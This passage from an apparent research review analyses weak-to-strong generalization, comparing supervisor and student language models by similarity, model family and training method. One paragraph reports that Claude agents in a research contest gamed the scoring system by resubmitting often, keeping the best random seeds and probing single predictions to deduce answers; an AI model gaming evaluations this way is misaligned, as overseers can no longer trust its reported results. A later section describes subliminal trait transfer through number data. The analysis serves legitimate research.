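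Students can also learn from a weaker model's actions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained Llama 2 13B on records of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B carrying out tasks in simulated environments, and the student consistently beat its supervisor. The study reports the same effect with other model families and includes results for a Llama 3 8B student.

### How much the training method matters

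Plain training and a better method can give very different results for the same two models. The clearest evidence comes from a contest at Anthropic between human researchers and Claude agents, in which PGR rose from 0.23 to 0.97 with the same two Qwen models. Wen and colleagues describe five other methods the agents developed, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93.

One of these methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the student's own judgement. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, trains the student on only half of the weak labels, chosen largely for how well they fit patterns in its internal representations. Both give the student's existing knowledge more influence. If the best methods work this way, the choice of supervisor, including its family, may matter less than in plain training.

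The highest figures need some caution because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring system as often as they liked, which effectively made the test set part of development. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best, while others changed single predictions and worked out the right answers from the effect on the score. However, the best method carried over to separate mathematics and coding datasets, and a second one carried over to mathematics only. The 0.78 method brought no significant improvement in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers suspect that they had not found a good way to extract Sonnet's own preferences.

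The choice of method also made a large difference in the other studies. For the pair of Llama models with shifted data, PGR ranged from −0.29 to 0.75, and the best result came from a method with three weak supervisors. For GPT-2 and Qwen 14B on SciQ, PGR ranged from 0.32 to 0.65. The best method there had the advantage of using true labels from another dataset to teach the student which questions it could answer.

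These ranges are wider than most of the differences between pairs, so a cross-family result from one study cannot be compared with a same-family result from another unless the studies used the same training methods.

### The pairs side by side

The table gives results for plain training or other established methods, except in the *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* row, which shows the effect of the filter. In each of the first three pairs, the supervisor and student share a brand name, and the rest are cross-family.

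| Supervisor → student | Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 medium | Public reproduction | Science questions | Student ahead by 0.5 points, PGR 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | Text classification | Student ahead by 0.5 points, PGR 0.31 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat → Qwen3 4B base | Wen and colleagues | Chat preferences | PGR 0.23 at best |
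| GPT-2 → Qwen 14B | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Three question sets | Student ahead on all three, PGR 0.04 to 0.46 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | EleutherAI | 21 datasets | Student ahead on all 21 |
| AlexNet → DINO | Burns and colleagues | Photographs | Student ahead by 7.6 points, PGR 0.42 |
| GPT-2 → OPT | *Super(ficial)-alignment* | Harmlessness, reward modelling | Student ahead in most cases |
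| GPT-2 → OPT or Mistral 7B | *Super(ficial)-alignment* | Harmlessness, preference optimisation | Student behind with the two smallest supervisors, mixed with the others |
| Gemma 2B → Llama 2 70B | *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* | School mathematics | Filter adds 27 points to plain training |
| Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B or Mistral 7B → GPT-3.5 Turbo | Somerstep and colleagues | Mathematics | Student often below its own starting accuracy |

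In classification, a student can learn from the labels of a model from another family, with a different developer, tokenizer and training corpus, and become more accurate than that model. The failures in preference optimisation and mathematics are not evidence against crossing families, because those experiments also used different tasks and training methods.

We can't conclude from this list that a supervisor from another family works better than one from the same family. That would require training the same student by the same method with equally accurate supervisors from different families. Most of the studies have no same-family pair for comparison, and in those that do, the supervisors usually differ in ability too. One of the few direct comparisons is an experiment that swaps Llama and Qwen models in preference training.

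## Do students gain more from supervisors whose errors differ from theirs?

On yes-or-no language tasks, students have gained most when their errors were least similar to their supervisors'. The evidence comes mainly from one study, by Goel and colleagues, and differences in accuracy account for most of the pattern. Goel and colleagues hypothesized that a student improves partly by acquiring complementary knowledge from its supervisor, so it should gain less from a supervisor that makes the same mistakes.

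### The experiment

Goel and colleagues used four supervisors with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small Llama 3.2 model and Microsoft's phi-2. The students were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each supervisor taught each student on 15 tasks, which makes 12 pairs and 180 training runs. (The paper's list of models gives the Llama supervisor as the 1B version. Its results tables name the 3B version, and the 1B model is among those the researchers dropped, so the supervisor was almost certainly the 3B.)

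The tasks include science questions, reading comprehension, classifying the sentiment of tweets, and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For datasets with several answer options, the researchers kept the right answer and one random wrong answer.

Before the weak-to-strong training, they measured similarity by calculating the CAPA between the fine-tuned supervisor and the initial student on 1,000 validation items. Then they trained the student on the supervisor's labels and measured its gain on the test set. Similarity could therefore be used to predict the gain. Earlier theoretical work instead used misfit, the disagreement between supervisor and student, which can be measured only after training.

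### The correlation

Students tended to gain less the more similar they were to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 (−1 would put every point on a falling straight line). The relationship was negative for each of the 12 pairs separately. It also appeared when similarity was measured with error consistency and, less clearly, with a metric based on the Jensen-Shannon distance.

A supervisor that is much more accurate than its student has more to teach it, whatever the pattern of their errors. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation between similarity and gain, controlling for the accuracy gap (the supervisor's accuracy minus the student's initial accuracy). This removes from both similarity and gain whatever a linear relationship with the accuracy gap can predict, then correlates what is left. The partial correlation was −0.35 (p < 0.01).

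Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one quantity that the other can account for. That share falls from about 72% (0.85²) to about 12% (0.35²), and the 12% is a share of only the variance that the accuracy gap doesn't account for.

Such a large drop is possible only if the accuracy gap is strongly correlated with similarity, with gain or with both. If it is equally correlated with both, those correlations must be about 0.88 in size. The accuracy gap alone would then account for about 77% of the variance in gain, and adding similarity would raise this to only about 80%. Anyone who has the true answers needed to calculate CAPA can also measure the accuracy gap, so similarity might add little to a forecast.

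### Why the result is about gain and not PGR

The averages over all 180 runs show how the two measures differ. The last row counts an item as correct if either the supervisor or the ceiling model got it right.

| | Average accuracy | Compared with the initial student |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 75.1% | – |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 points |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% | +7.4 points |
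| Strong ceiling | 86.3% | +11.2 points |
| Supervisor or ceiling model correct | 89.2% | +14.1 points |

The trained student beat its supervisor by 3.3 points, and the ceiling was 7.1 points above the supervisor, so PGR was about 0.46. (This is the PGR of the average scores. The average of 180 separate PGRs could be quite different, because PGR is unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor.)

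More than half of the average gain, 4.1 of the 7.4 points, only brought the student up to its supervisor's level. We can write this as:

gain = (supervisor − initial student) + (trained student − supervisor)

The first term, the accuracy gap, is large whenever the student starts far behind its supervisor, and PGR does not include it. Suppose on one task a student starts at 55%, its supervisor scores 80%, the trained student 82% and the ceiling model 90%. The gain is 27 points, but PGR is 0.2. On another task the four scores are 80%, 82%, 86% and 88%, which gives a gain of 6 points and a PGR of 0.67. If the models' errors were less similar on the first task than on the second, lower similarity would go with a larger gain and a lower PGR.

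The partial correlation is more closely related to PGR. Among runs with the same accuracy gap, a larger gain means a larger lead over the supervisor, which is the numerator of PGR. But the denominator, the distance from supervisor to ceiling, also varies between tasks, so a negative partial correlation with gain doesn't imply a negative one with PGR.

### Elicitation or complementary knowledge?

A large gain could also come from elicitation. CAPA compares the answers that models give, so it cannot detect an ability that the student has but does not yet show. To separate the two explanations, Goel and colleagues trained a ceiling model for each student on the same half of the training data as the supervisor. They then sorted the test items into four groups by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had each answered correctly, and scored the weak-to-strong student on each group.

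| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Student correct, average | Range over the 12 pairs | Possible source of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% | 96.5–97.6% | Either |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% | 67.9–77.2% | Elicitation |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% | 34.9–50.2% | Complementary knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 10.7–13.8% | Random flips |

In the second row, the supervisor gets the items wrong, so Goel and colleagues credit the student's right answers to its own latent ability. In the third row, the large model gets the items wrong even after training on true labels, so they credit the supervisor. In the last row, neither source should help, but the questions are yes-or-no, so a student that changes its answer for any reason will be right. They found that about 10% or 11% of predictions change when a model trains on the other half of the true labels. They conclude that 42.2%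 is far more than random flips would produce, and that students acquire complementary knowledge, though elicitation contributes more.

However, 10% to 12% is probably too low a benchmark for the third row. Suppose that 10% of the ceiling model's answers change when it trains on the other half. Its accuracy should stay about the same, so about half of the changes correct an error, which is 5% of all items. The ceiling model is wrong on only 13.7% of items, so retraining it on true labels would correct about 36% of its errors (5 / 13.7) without any help from a supervisor. The share could be even higher for items that a smaller model can answer. The last row is not a neutral benchmark either, because the supervisor's labels there favour the wrong answer.

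So a good part of the 42.2% may come from instability in the large model. This estimate assumes that the reported flip rate, measured by retraining both the weak and strong models, holds for the strong models alone. One could test this directly by retraining the ceiling model on true labels from the other half and scoring it on the items in the third row. If it also got about 42% of them right, the supervisor's knowledge would not be needed to explain the result.

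The middle rows also show how selectively the students followed their supervisors. When the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree on a yes-or-no question, the student must agree with one of them. On average, students agreed with the supervisor on 42% of these questions when the supervisor was right and on 28% when it was wrong, so they were somewhat more likely to follow its correct labels.

Students that followed their supervisors more when the supervisors were right usually also followed them more when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, with phi-2 as its supervisor, scored 50.2% on the items that only the supervisor got right and 67.9% on those that only the ceiling model got right. Qwen2.5 7B, with the Llama supervisor, scored 36.2% and 77.2%. Across the 12 pairs, the two scores have a correlation of −0.89. So the pairs differ mainly in how much the student follows its supervisor, and less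 in how well it tells correct labels from wrong ones.

Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis on the items used for weak-to-strong training. The students were right on 59% of the training items that only the supervisor got right and 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right, compared with 42.2% and 71.9% on the test set. So the students had fitted many of the supervisor's labels during training, but relied more on their prior knowledge for new questions.

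### The higher ceiling

Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling is too low because it leaves out the supervisor's knowledge. Their alternative ceiling, shown in the last row of the table of averages, is 14.1 points above the initial student. The trained students covered only about a third of the distance from their supervisors to this ceiling. The researchers suggest that better training methods could use more of the supervisor's complementary knowledge.

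To reach this ceiling, a student would have to match whichever model was correct every time the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed. In the situation the experiment is meant to represent, no one has the true labels needed to check whether it did.

This combined score also rises whenever two models' errors differ at all. If two copies of the ceiling model disagreed on 10% of items, at least one would be right on about 91% of items (86.3% plus 5%), more than the 89.2% for the supervisor and ceiling model. The higher combined score does show that supervisors get some items right that the large models get wrong, but the large models might have got many of those items right after training on a different sample of true labels.

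### Students that start near chance

A student that starts near chance has plenty of room to improve, but the gap in accuracy limits its error consistency with a good supervisor. If the supervisor scores 80%, error consistency can be at most 0.47 for a student that starts at 55% and 1 for a student that starts at 80%. If training brings both students to 84% entirely through elicitation, the first gains 29 points and the second gains 4. Low similarity would then tend to go with high gain even though neither student had learned anything from the supervisor beyond what the task was.

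Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* how accuracy affects error consistency. When two classifiers are equally accurate, the measure equals the share of responses that one would have copied from the other if the rest were independent. When their accuracies differ, it also depends on the size of the difference. For example, if a student copies 30% of its responses from a supervisor that is 85% accurate, error consistency is 0.30 when the student is also 85% accurate, but 0.18 when the student is only 60% accurate. Klein and colleagues note that their analysis also applies to Goel and colleagues' variant of the measure.

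A student's uncertainty also lowers its CAPA score. A student that has not learned what the task is, and gives both answers a probability of 0.5 on every item, has a CAPA of 0 with any supervisor. It would count as very different from its supervisor, although it has no distinctive errors.

A related problem is that the student's initial accuracy affects both similarity and gain. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes the same problem in trials of blood-pressure drugs, where patients with the highest initial pressure seemed to benefit most. That association disappeared when more appropriate statistical methods were used. Goel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring similarity and gain on different items. But both measures still depend on the same initial student, so if its classifier head happened to be poor, similarity would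 be lower and the gain larger.

Controlling for the accuracy gap only partly addresses this. A student that starts at 60% with a supervisor at 65% has the same accuracy gap as one that starts at 90% with a supervisor at 95%, but the first can improve by 40 points and the second by only 10. The first student is also likely to be less sure of its answers, which lowers CAPA. The partial correlation of −0.35 could therefore partly reflect room for improvement. A stronger analysis would also control for the student's initial accuracy and the ceiling on each task.

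### Fifteen tasks rather than 180 independent results

The 180 runs are not independent tests of the hypothesis. Goel and colleagues report that similarity depends mostly on the task and little on the pair. The 12 results for each task therefore form a cluster, and anything unusual about the task can affect all of them. The negative relationship appears within each of the 12 pairs, but these results are not independent either, because every pair worked on the same 15 tasks.

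This makes a p-value calculated from 180 points hard to trust. In the extreme case, the 12 results for each task would carry no more information than a single result, leaving 15 data points. A correlation of −0.85 would still be highly significant, but a partial correlation of −0.35 would not be (p of about 0.2). The effective number of data points is somewhere between 15 and 180, and an analysis that allowed for clustering could settle whether the partial correlation is significant.

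The clustering also limits the correlation's use in choosing a supervisor. Students gained more on tasks where their errors were less similar to their supervisors', but this doesn't mean that a student would gain more on a given task from switching to a supervisor with less similar errors. Tasks differ in many other ways, including how much of the relevant ability the student acquired in pretraining and how easily a small model can learn the task.

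Comparing the pairs within each task would address the question more directly, but similarity varies little within a task and the measurements are noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide with 400 items. It would be about 0.13 wide with the 1,000 items that Goel and colleagues used. Noise of this size could easily hide or reverse small differences between supervisors.

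### The supervisors left out

Goel and colleagues also tested three other supervisors with the same students: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Hugging Face's SmolLM 1.7B. On some tasks these supervisors were less accurate than the initial student, and the student's accuracy fell after training on their labels. The researchers removed all three from the analysis and explained this in an appendix. The published correlations therefore cover four of the seven supervisors they tried.

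The omission matters because the researchers selected the supervisors partly by the outcome they were studying. A poor supervisor can differ greatly from its student simply because it makes many errors that the student does not, and differences of that kind are of little use to the student. Runs with such supervisors would combine low similarity with a negative gain, the opposite of the reported pattern. Including them might have weakened the correlation of −0.85. The effect on the partial correlation is harder to predict, since it already partly accounts for the supervisor's accuracy. In any case, the result applies to supervisors that are generally better at the task than the student is at the start.

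A student can lose accuracy under a poor supervisor and still have a positive PGR. Suppose it starts at 80% accuracy, learns from a 70% supervisor and ends at 76%, with a ceiling of 85%. Its gain is −4 points and its PGR is 0.4. Such a run would count as a success in EleutherAI's experiment, which compared students with their supervisors. That experiment used a Qwen supervisor the same size as one of the supervisors Goel and colleagues dropped.

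Goel and colleagues also left out HellaSwag, a dataset that tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text. Both supervisors and students often scored below 60% on it, where guessing gives 50%. This omission is easier to defend, because models that have barely learned a task provide little information about similarity or gain.

### Does dissimilarity cause the gain?

Goel and colleagues say they have found a correlation but have not established causation. To do so, they would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

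They nevertheless consider similarity informative because it predicts gain before training begins, and some of the relationship remains after they control for the accuracy gap. It may also help explain why gains vary so much between tasks, which Burns and colleagues had left open. They take the 42.2% in the four-way split as direct evidence that students can learn things from their supervisors that training on true labels did not bring out. They also point to earlier work in which diversity among teachers or training examples seemed useful, including studies of image classifiers that learn from one another and chess models that surpass the people whose games they trained on.

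The timing shows that training didn't produce the difference in similarity, but there could still be a common cause, and the student's poor initial performance is an obvious candidate. The four-way split is better evidence about the mechanism, but its benchmark needs the correction described above.

Later theoretical work suggests that no measure of the supervisor's errors alone could fully predict what a student will gain. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study students that learn by a linear rule and show that the student's gain depends on which of the supervisor's errors it can reproduce. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Their proof does not cover the fine-tuning of whole language models, but it gives a reason to expect that two supervisors whose errors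 differ equally from a student's could have quite different effects on that student.

A more direct test would keep the student and task fixed, choose supervisors with nearly equal accuracy, and compare those whose errors resemble the student's with those whose errors do not. The comparison would need to be repeated on enough tasks to average out the noise, with enough validation items to measure small differences in similarity reliably.

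## Does a supervisor from another family help more than one from the same family?

A supervisor from another family probably doesn't help much more than one from the same family. Few studies allow a fair comparison, and in those that do, average results for same-family and cross-family pairs differ by less than one point. Results usually depend more on which supervisor and student are used than on whether they come from the same family.

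This is compatible with the strong correlation between dissimilar errors and larger gains. A supervisor from another family can only help in this way if its errors are more dissimilar than those of a same-family supervisor, and in the main experiment they hardly were.

### Similarity depends mostly on the task

In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, similarity varied mainly between tasks and little between pairs, so the overall correlation largely reflects differences between tasks. Three of the 12 pairs had a supervisor and student from the same family. If family had a large effect on similarity, those three would have differed from the other nine on every task.

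The same paper includes an experiment in which nine models judged whether written answers from 39 models were correct. The judges favoured models from other families whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B also seemed to favour its own family. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

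### Three families in both roles

The weak-to-strong experiment used one supervisor and one student from each of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, giving three same-family pairs and six cross-family pairs. Goel and colleagues did not compare the two groups, but we can, using their results for each pair.

The table shows how often the student was right on two of the four groups of test items. The first number is for elicitation items, which only the ceiling model got right, and the second is for complementary items, which only the supervisor got right. The same-family pairs are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

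| Supervisor | Gemma 2 9B student | Qwen2.5 7B student | Llama 3.1 8B student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 71.0 / 45.2 | 75.0 / 34.9 | 72.3 / 40.1 | 72.8 / 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.4 / 47.1 | 73.3 / 36.9 | 72.1 / 39.6 | 71.6 / 41.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.0 / 46.2 | 77.2 / 36.2 | 73.4 / 41.7 | 73.9 / 41.4 |
| Average | 70.5 / 46.2 | 75.2 / 36.0 | 72.6 / 40.5 | 72.7 / 40.9 |

On the elicitation items, same-family pairs average 72.6% and cross-family pairs 72.8%. On the complementary items, the averages are 41.3% and 40.7%.

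The comparison is fair because the grid is balanced. Each supervisor and each student appears in one of the three same-family pairs and two of the six cross-family pairs, so each has a weight of one third in both averages. If the Llama supervisor added 3 points to the score of every student it taught, both averages would rise by 1 point and the difference between them would not change.

Without this balance, differences between students could easily mask a family effect or be mistaken for one. On elicitation items, student averages range from 70.5% for Gemma to 75.2% for Qwen, and on complementary items from 36.0% for Qwen to 46.2% for Gemma. The comparison of GPT-2 and Qwen supervisors in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is not balanced in this way, because its only student was a Qwen model.

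### The phi-2 supervisor

The fourth supervisor, phi-2, is not in the grid because none of the students came from its family. Its students averaged 46.2% on complementary items, the highest figure for any supervisor, and 69.3% on elicitation items, the lowest. They followed their supervisor more often than other students did, whether it was right or wrong.

Counting phi-2's three pairs as cross-family would raise the cross-family average on complementary items to 42.5%, above the same-family figure of 41.3%. That difference would come from one unusual model, so it wouldn't show that students learn more from unrelated supervisors. Phi-2 may stand out because of its training data.

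The pattern reversed on the items used for weak-to-strong training. Phi-2's students were right on 57.6% of the complementary items, compared with 59.4% for the nine pairs in the grid, and on 58.3% of the elicitation items, compared with 55.7%. So they fitted phi-2's labels slightly less closely during training but followed phi-2 more on new questions. This may be because phi-2's labels contained fewer quirks specific to single items and more patterns that also applied to new questions.

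### How precise is the grid?

Goel and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, but we can roughly estimate the noise from the grid. After we adjust for the average of each supervisor and each student, individual pairs still deviate from what we would expect by up to about 1 point. Same-family pairs are 0.3 points behind on elicitation items and 0.6 points ahead on complementary items. If we treat the deviations that family does not explain as noise, the 95% margins of error for these differences are 2.0 and 2.1 points. The margins are themselves uncertain because there are only nine pairs.

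Even a difference of 2 points on these items would barely change a student's overall accuracy. The average accuracies imply that elicitation items make up about 10% of the test set and complementary items about 3%. Both models are right on about 76% of items and wrong on about 11%. Weighting the students' scores on all four groups by these sizes puts same-family pairs about 0.25 percentage points ahead in overall accuracy, plus or minus about 0.3. By comparison, weak-to-strong training raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points.

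This calculation assumes that the four groups are the same size for every pair, which they are not. A supervisor from another family might disagree with the ceiling model more often, but that alone would not help much. Suppose two supervisors are equally accurate, but for every 100 items the second has one more elicitation item and one more complementary item, in place of one item that the supervisor and the ceiling model both got right and one that both got wrong. At the average rates, a student gets 1.14 of the two new items right (0.72 + 0.42), compared with 1.09 of the two old ones (0.97 + 0.12), so its accuracy rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

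It is unclear whether the Llama supervisor was the 1B or the 3B model, but the same model supervised all three students, so the comparison is still balanced.

### Are a relative's labels easier to learn?

On the training items, students followed a same-family supervisor's labels slightly more often than a cross-family supervisor's, whether the labels were right or wrong. Students with a same-family supervisor answered 60.8% of the complementary items and 55.1% of the elicitation items correctly, compared with 58.8% and 56.1% for students with a cross-family supervisor. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they mostly disappear on new questions.

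*When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) reports a similar tendency in ordinary teaching, where the teachers are the stronger models. For each question, the researchers scored answers from nine teachers by the gradient each answer produced, which indicates how much training on it would change the student. Three of the teachers were from the same family as the Qwen2.5 3B student, so random selection would pick a same-family answer 33% of the time. For the Llama 3.2 3B student, which had one same-family teacher, the figure would be 11%. Choosing the answer with the smallest gradient picked same-family teachers more often than random selection would on both datasets tested. The study describes family as only a coarse proxy for similar training data, and its full selection method still chose many answers from other families.

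### Swapping supervisors in preference training

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used each of two supervisors, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, to train both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. The students learned from chat replies instead of yes-or-no labels.

The method needs two versions of the supervisor, one from before preference training and one from after it. When the supervisor writes a reply, the researchers score each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as follows:

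score = (1 − α) · log(p_after / p_before) + α · log(p_after)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the two versions give to the token. The first term favours tokens that became more likely through preference training, and α sets how much weight the ordinary probability gets. The researchers exclude any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one. The student learns to imitate the resulting replies, then to prefer them to its own. The method works across families without changes because the two versions belong to the same supervisor and the student sees only finished text.

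The researchers tested the students on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On both, a GPT-4 model judges whether a student's reply is better than one from a reference model. Each benchmark has a raw win rate and one adjusted for superficial features such as length or style, and the researchers averaged all four rates.

According to the study, cross-family results are about 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on average. Its tables show this for only one of the two students. The Qwen student scored 52.7 with the Qwen supervisor and 51.7 with the Llama supervisor. The Llama student did better with the supervisor from the other family, scoring 42.8 with Qwen and 41.6 with Llama. (The text gives the cross-family score as 42.1, but the four results in the table average 42.8. Either figure is above 41.6.)

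Both students scored about 1 point higher with the Qwen supervisor than with the Llama supervisor. The Qwen supervisor also scored higher on these benchmarks itself, averaging about 38 after standard preference training, compared with 31 for the Llama supervisor. Averaged over the two students, same-family pairs scored 47.15 and cross-family pairs 47.25.

Most of the differences between same-family and other-family supervisors are well within the error bars. For the Qwen student, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.9 ± 1.6 with the same-family supervisor and 50.6 ± 1.6 with the other. Only the length-adjusted win rates differ by more than their error bars, with the same-family supervisor ahead by 0.9 points for the Qwen student and behind by 0.9 for the Llama student. The error bars are about as large as we would expect from the limited number of test prompts alone, so they probably don't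 include the variation between training runs.

The study also tried the swap with four other training methods, including plain imitation of the supervisor's replies and the confidence loss. Three of these four methods left both students well below their starting scores, whichever supervisor they had. For all five methods, the same-family and cross-family averages differed by no more than 0.2 points.

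### A second swap, with reasoning and search

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained students on comparisons between two weaker models from the same family, one larger than the other. Both models answered the same question, and the researchers trained the student to prefer the larger model's answer, which is usually but not always better. The reasoning questions came from GSM8K, and the research questions came from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches.

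The students were Qwen3 8B and Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, so it counts here as a Llama model. Two of the supervising pairs, Qwen3 (4B and 1.7B) and Llama 3.2 (3B and 1B), allow another two-by-two comparison, in which each student is supervised by a pair from its own family and by a pair from the other. The table shows these results below those for chat replies.

| Task | Student | Before training | Qwen supervision | Llama supervision |
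|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | Qwen2.5 7B | 35.2 | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| Chat replies | Llama 3 8B | 26.5 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Reasoning | Qwen3 8B | 72.5 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Reasoning | Tülu 3 8B | 69.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 |
| Search | Qwen3 8B | 50.7 | 52.9 | 50.9 |
| Search | Tülu 3 8B | 48.7 | 51.3 | 49.2 |

Qwen supervision was better in every row. On reasoning, same-family pairs average 72.45 and cross-family pairs 72.6; on search, they average 51.05 and 51.1. Each student appears once in each group, so the groups differ by the same amount in weak-to-strong gain as in score. PGR can't be calculated directly, because neither study trained a ceiling model.

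Sun and colleagues also used supervision from DeepSeek-R1 models for reasoning and from two families of specialised search models. The sources ranked in the same order for both students, with DeepSeek-R1 best for reasoning and Search-R1 best for search. Llama supervision ranked last on both tasks, even for the student built on Llama.

### A case where a shared model matters greatly

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5 7B to love cats and had it write a million sequences of numbers. They then trained two students on the sequences. After training, the first student, another copy of Qwen2.5 7B, named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The second, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training.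 The researchers ran each setting once, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

The numbers have nothing to do with cats, so the trait is presumably passed on through patterns specific to the model that wrote them, which a copy of that model can easily learn. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the labels carry information about the task itself, which a capable student from any family can use. The supervisor is also smaller than the student, so the two cannot be copies of one model. The large effect in the numbers experiment therefore comes from models much more closely related than two members of the same family, and from a very different kind of data.

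### Is the effect small, or are the tests too small?

The balanced comparisons cover yes-or-no questions, chat replies, reasoning and search. Neither same-family nor cross-family pairs had an advantage of even 1 point on new questions in any of them. A large effect of family should have appeared in at least one. Both swaps did show differences of 1 or 2 points between supervisors, and these were similar for both students.

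But all the comparisons involve Qwen and Llama, and only one adds a third family. Training noise could also hide a modest effect. When Sun and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, their merged models' scores on MuSiQue varied by about 3 points, which suggests a standard deviation of nearly 2. A two-by-two swap would need 25 to 30 training runs per pair to reliably detect a 1-point family effect on a single benchmark that noisy. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the noise, but the family comparisons in both swaps seem to come from single runs.

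Two effects could also cancel each other out. Students might find labels from a supervisor in their own family easier to learn, but learn more that is new from a supervisor in another family. The averages would then show little difference, even if the choice of family mattered for particular pairs or tasks. Li and Cai show mathematically that the best supervisor for one student need not be the best for another. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the supervisors' errors had a strong structure, and 0.70 when they did not. The language-model studies have not yet found a clear case in which the better of two supervisors for one student is the worse one for another.

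The first reading is more convincing on yes-or-no tasks, where the grid makes it unlikely that a supervisor from another family helps more on average, unless the sizes of the four groups differ between pairs in a way that hides the advantage. In preference training, an effect of 1 or 2 points remains possible. Someone choosing between two supervisors would still do better to compare how well each performs the task than to look for one from a different family.

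## Why would a supervisor's different errors help a student?

A student copies the supervisor's errors that its own features can represent and tends to ignore the rest. Suppose a supervisor rates long film reviews too favourably. A student whose features track length can learn this bias as easily as it learns sentiment. If its features barely register length, the same errors act like random mistakes in the labels, and the student learns sentiment, which explains most of the labels. Different errors therefore help when the student cannot easily reproduce them, and a supervisor's errors can differ from the student's own without meeting that condition.

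Several theories formalize this idea for simplified students. Two of them seem to conflict on whether the supervisor should resemble the student, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about why the supervisor makes mistakes.

### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under certain conditions:

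student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. This improvement corresponds to the numerator of PGR, not the weak-to-strong gain.

The result has two main conditions. First, the functions that the student can learn must form a convex set, which means that the student can also learn any weighted average of two of them. The set is convex if training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Second, the set must contain the true function. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately if the student can only come close to the true function and sees a limited number of labels.

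The proof has a simple geometric picture. Treat each possible set of predictions as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. The functions that the student can learn form a region, with the truth inside it and the supervisor usually outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region is a flat surface, the line from the supervisor to that point meets it at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

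supervisor's error = misfit + student's error

If the region has a curved edge, the angle may be wider than 90 degrees, and the student is then even closer to the truth than this equation implies.

For example, suppose the truth is at (0, 0) and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. A supervisor at (1, 2) has a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Its student ends at the closest point on the axis, (1, 0), so the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 1. A supervisor at (2, 1) also has an error of 5, but its student ends at (2, 0), with a misfit of 1 and an error of 4. The ceiling model has no error here, so PGR, calculated from squared errors, is 0.8 with the first supervisor and 0.2 with the second. The supervisors are equally inaccurate, but most of the first one's error is vertical, and the student cannot reproduce vertical error.

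### Disagreement before and after training

Misfit is the disagreement that remains after training, whereas Goel and colleagues measured similarity before training. The two can be unrelated. In the example, a student trained by the first supervisor ends at (1, 0) wherever it starts on the axis. If it starts at (10, 0), its initial squared difference from the supervisor is 85, and training reduces its error from 100 to 1. If it starts at (0.5, 0), the initial squared difference is 4.25, and training raises its error from 0.25 to 1.

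The less similar student gains far more, although both students finish with identical predictions and the same misfit. The misfit result therefore cannot by itself explain why students with less similar supervisors gained more.

### How well misfit predicts improvement

Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship in simulations and on real tasks, including predicting the properties of molecules and scoring school essays. The student's improvement over its supervisor was usually close to the misfit. One experiment, on ratings of French public services, included cross-family pairs. The student was a large CamemBERT model, and the eight supervisors were five smaller CamemBERT models and three from another French family, FlauBERT. The results largely followed the same trend, but the researchers did not compare the families.

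A large misfit is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth better than the supervisor. When the researchers swapped the two models in their simulations, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a swap when both networks had very little pretraining data. The eight-layer network, nominally the stronger model, then had poorer features than the two-layer one.

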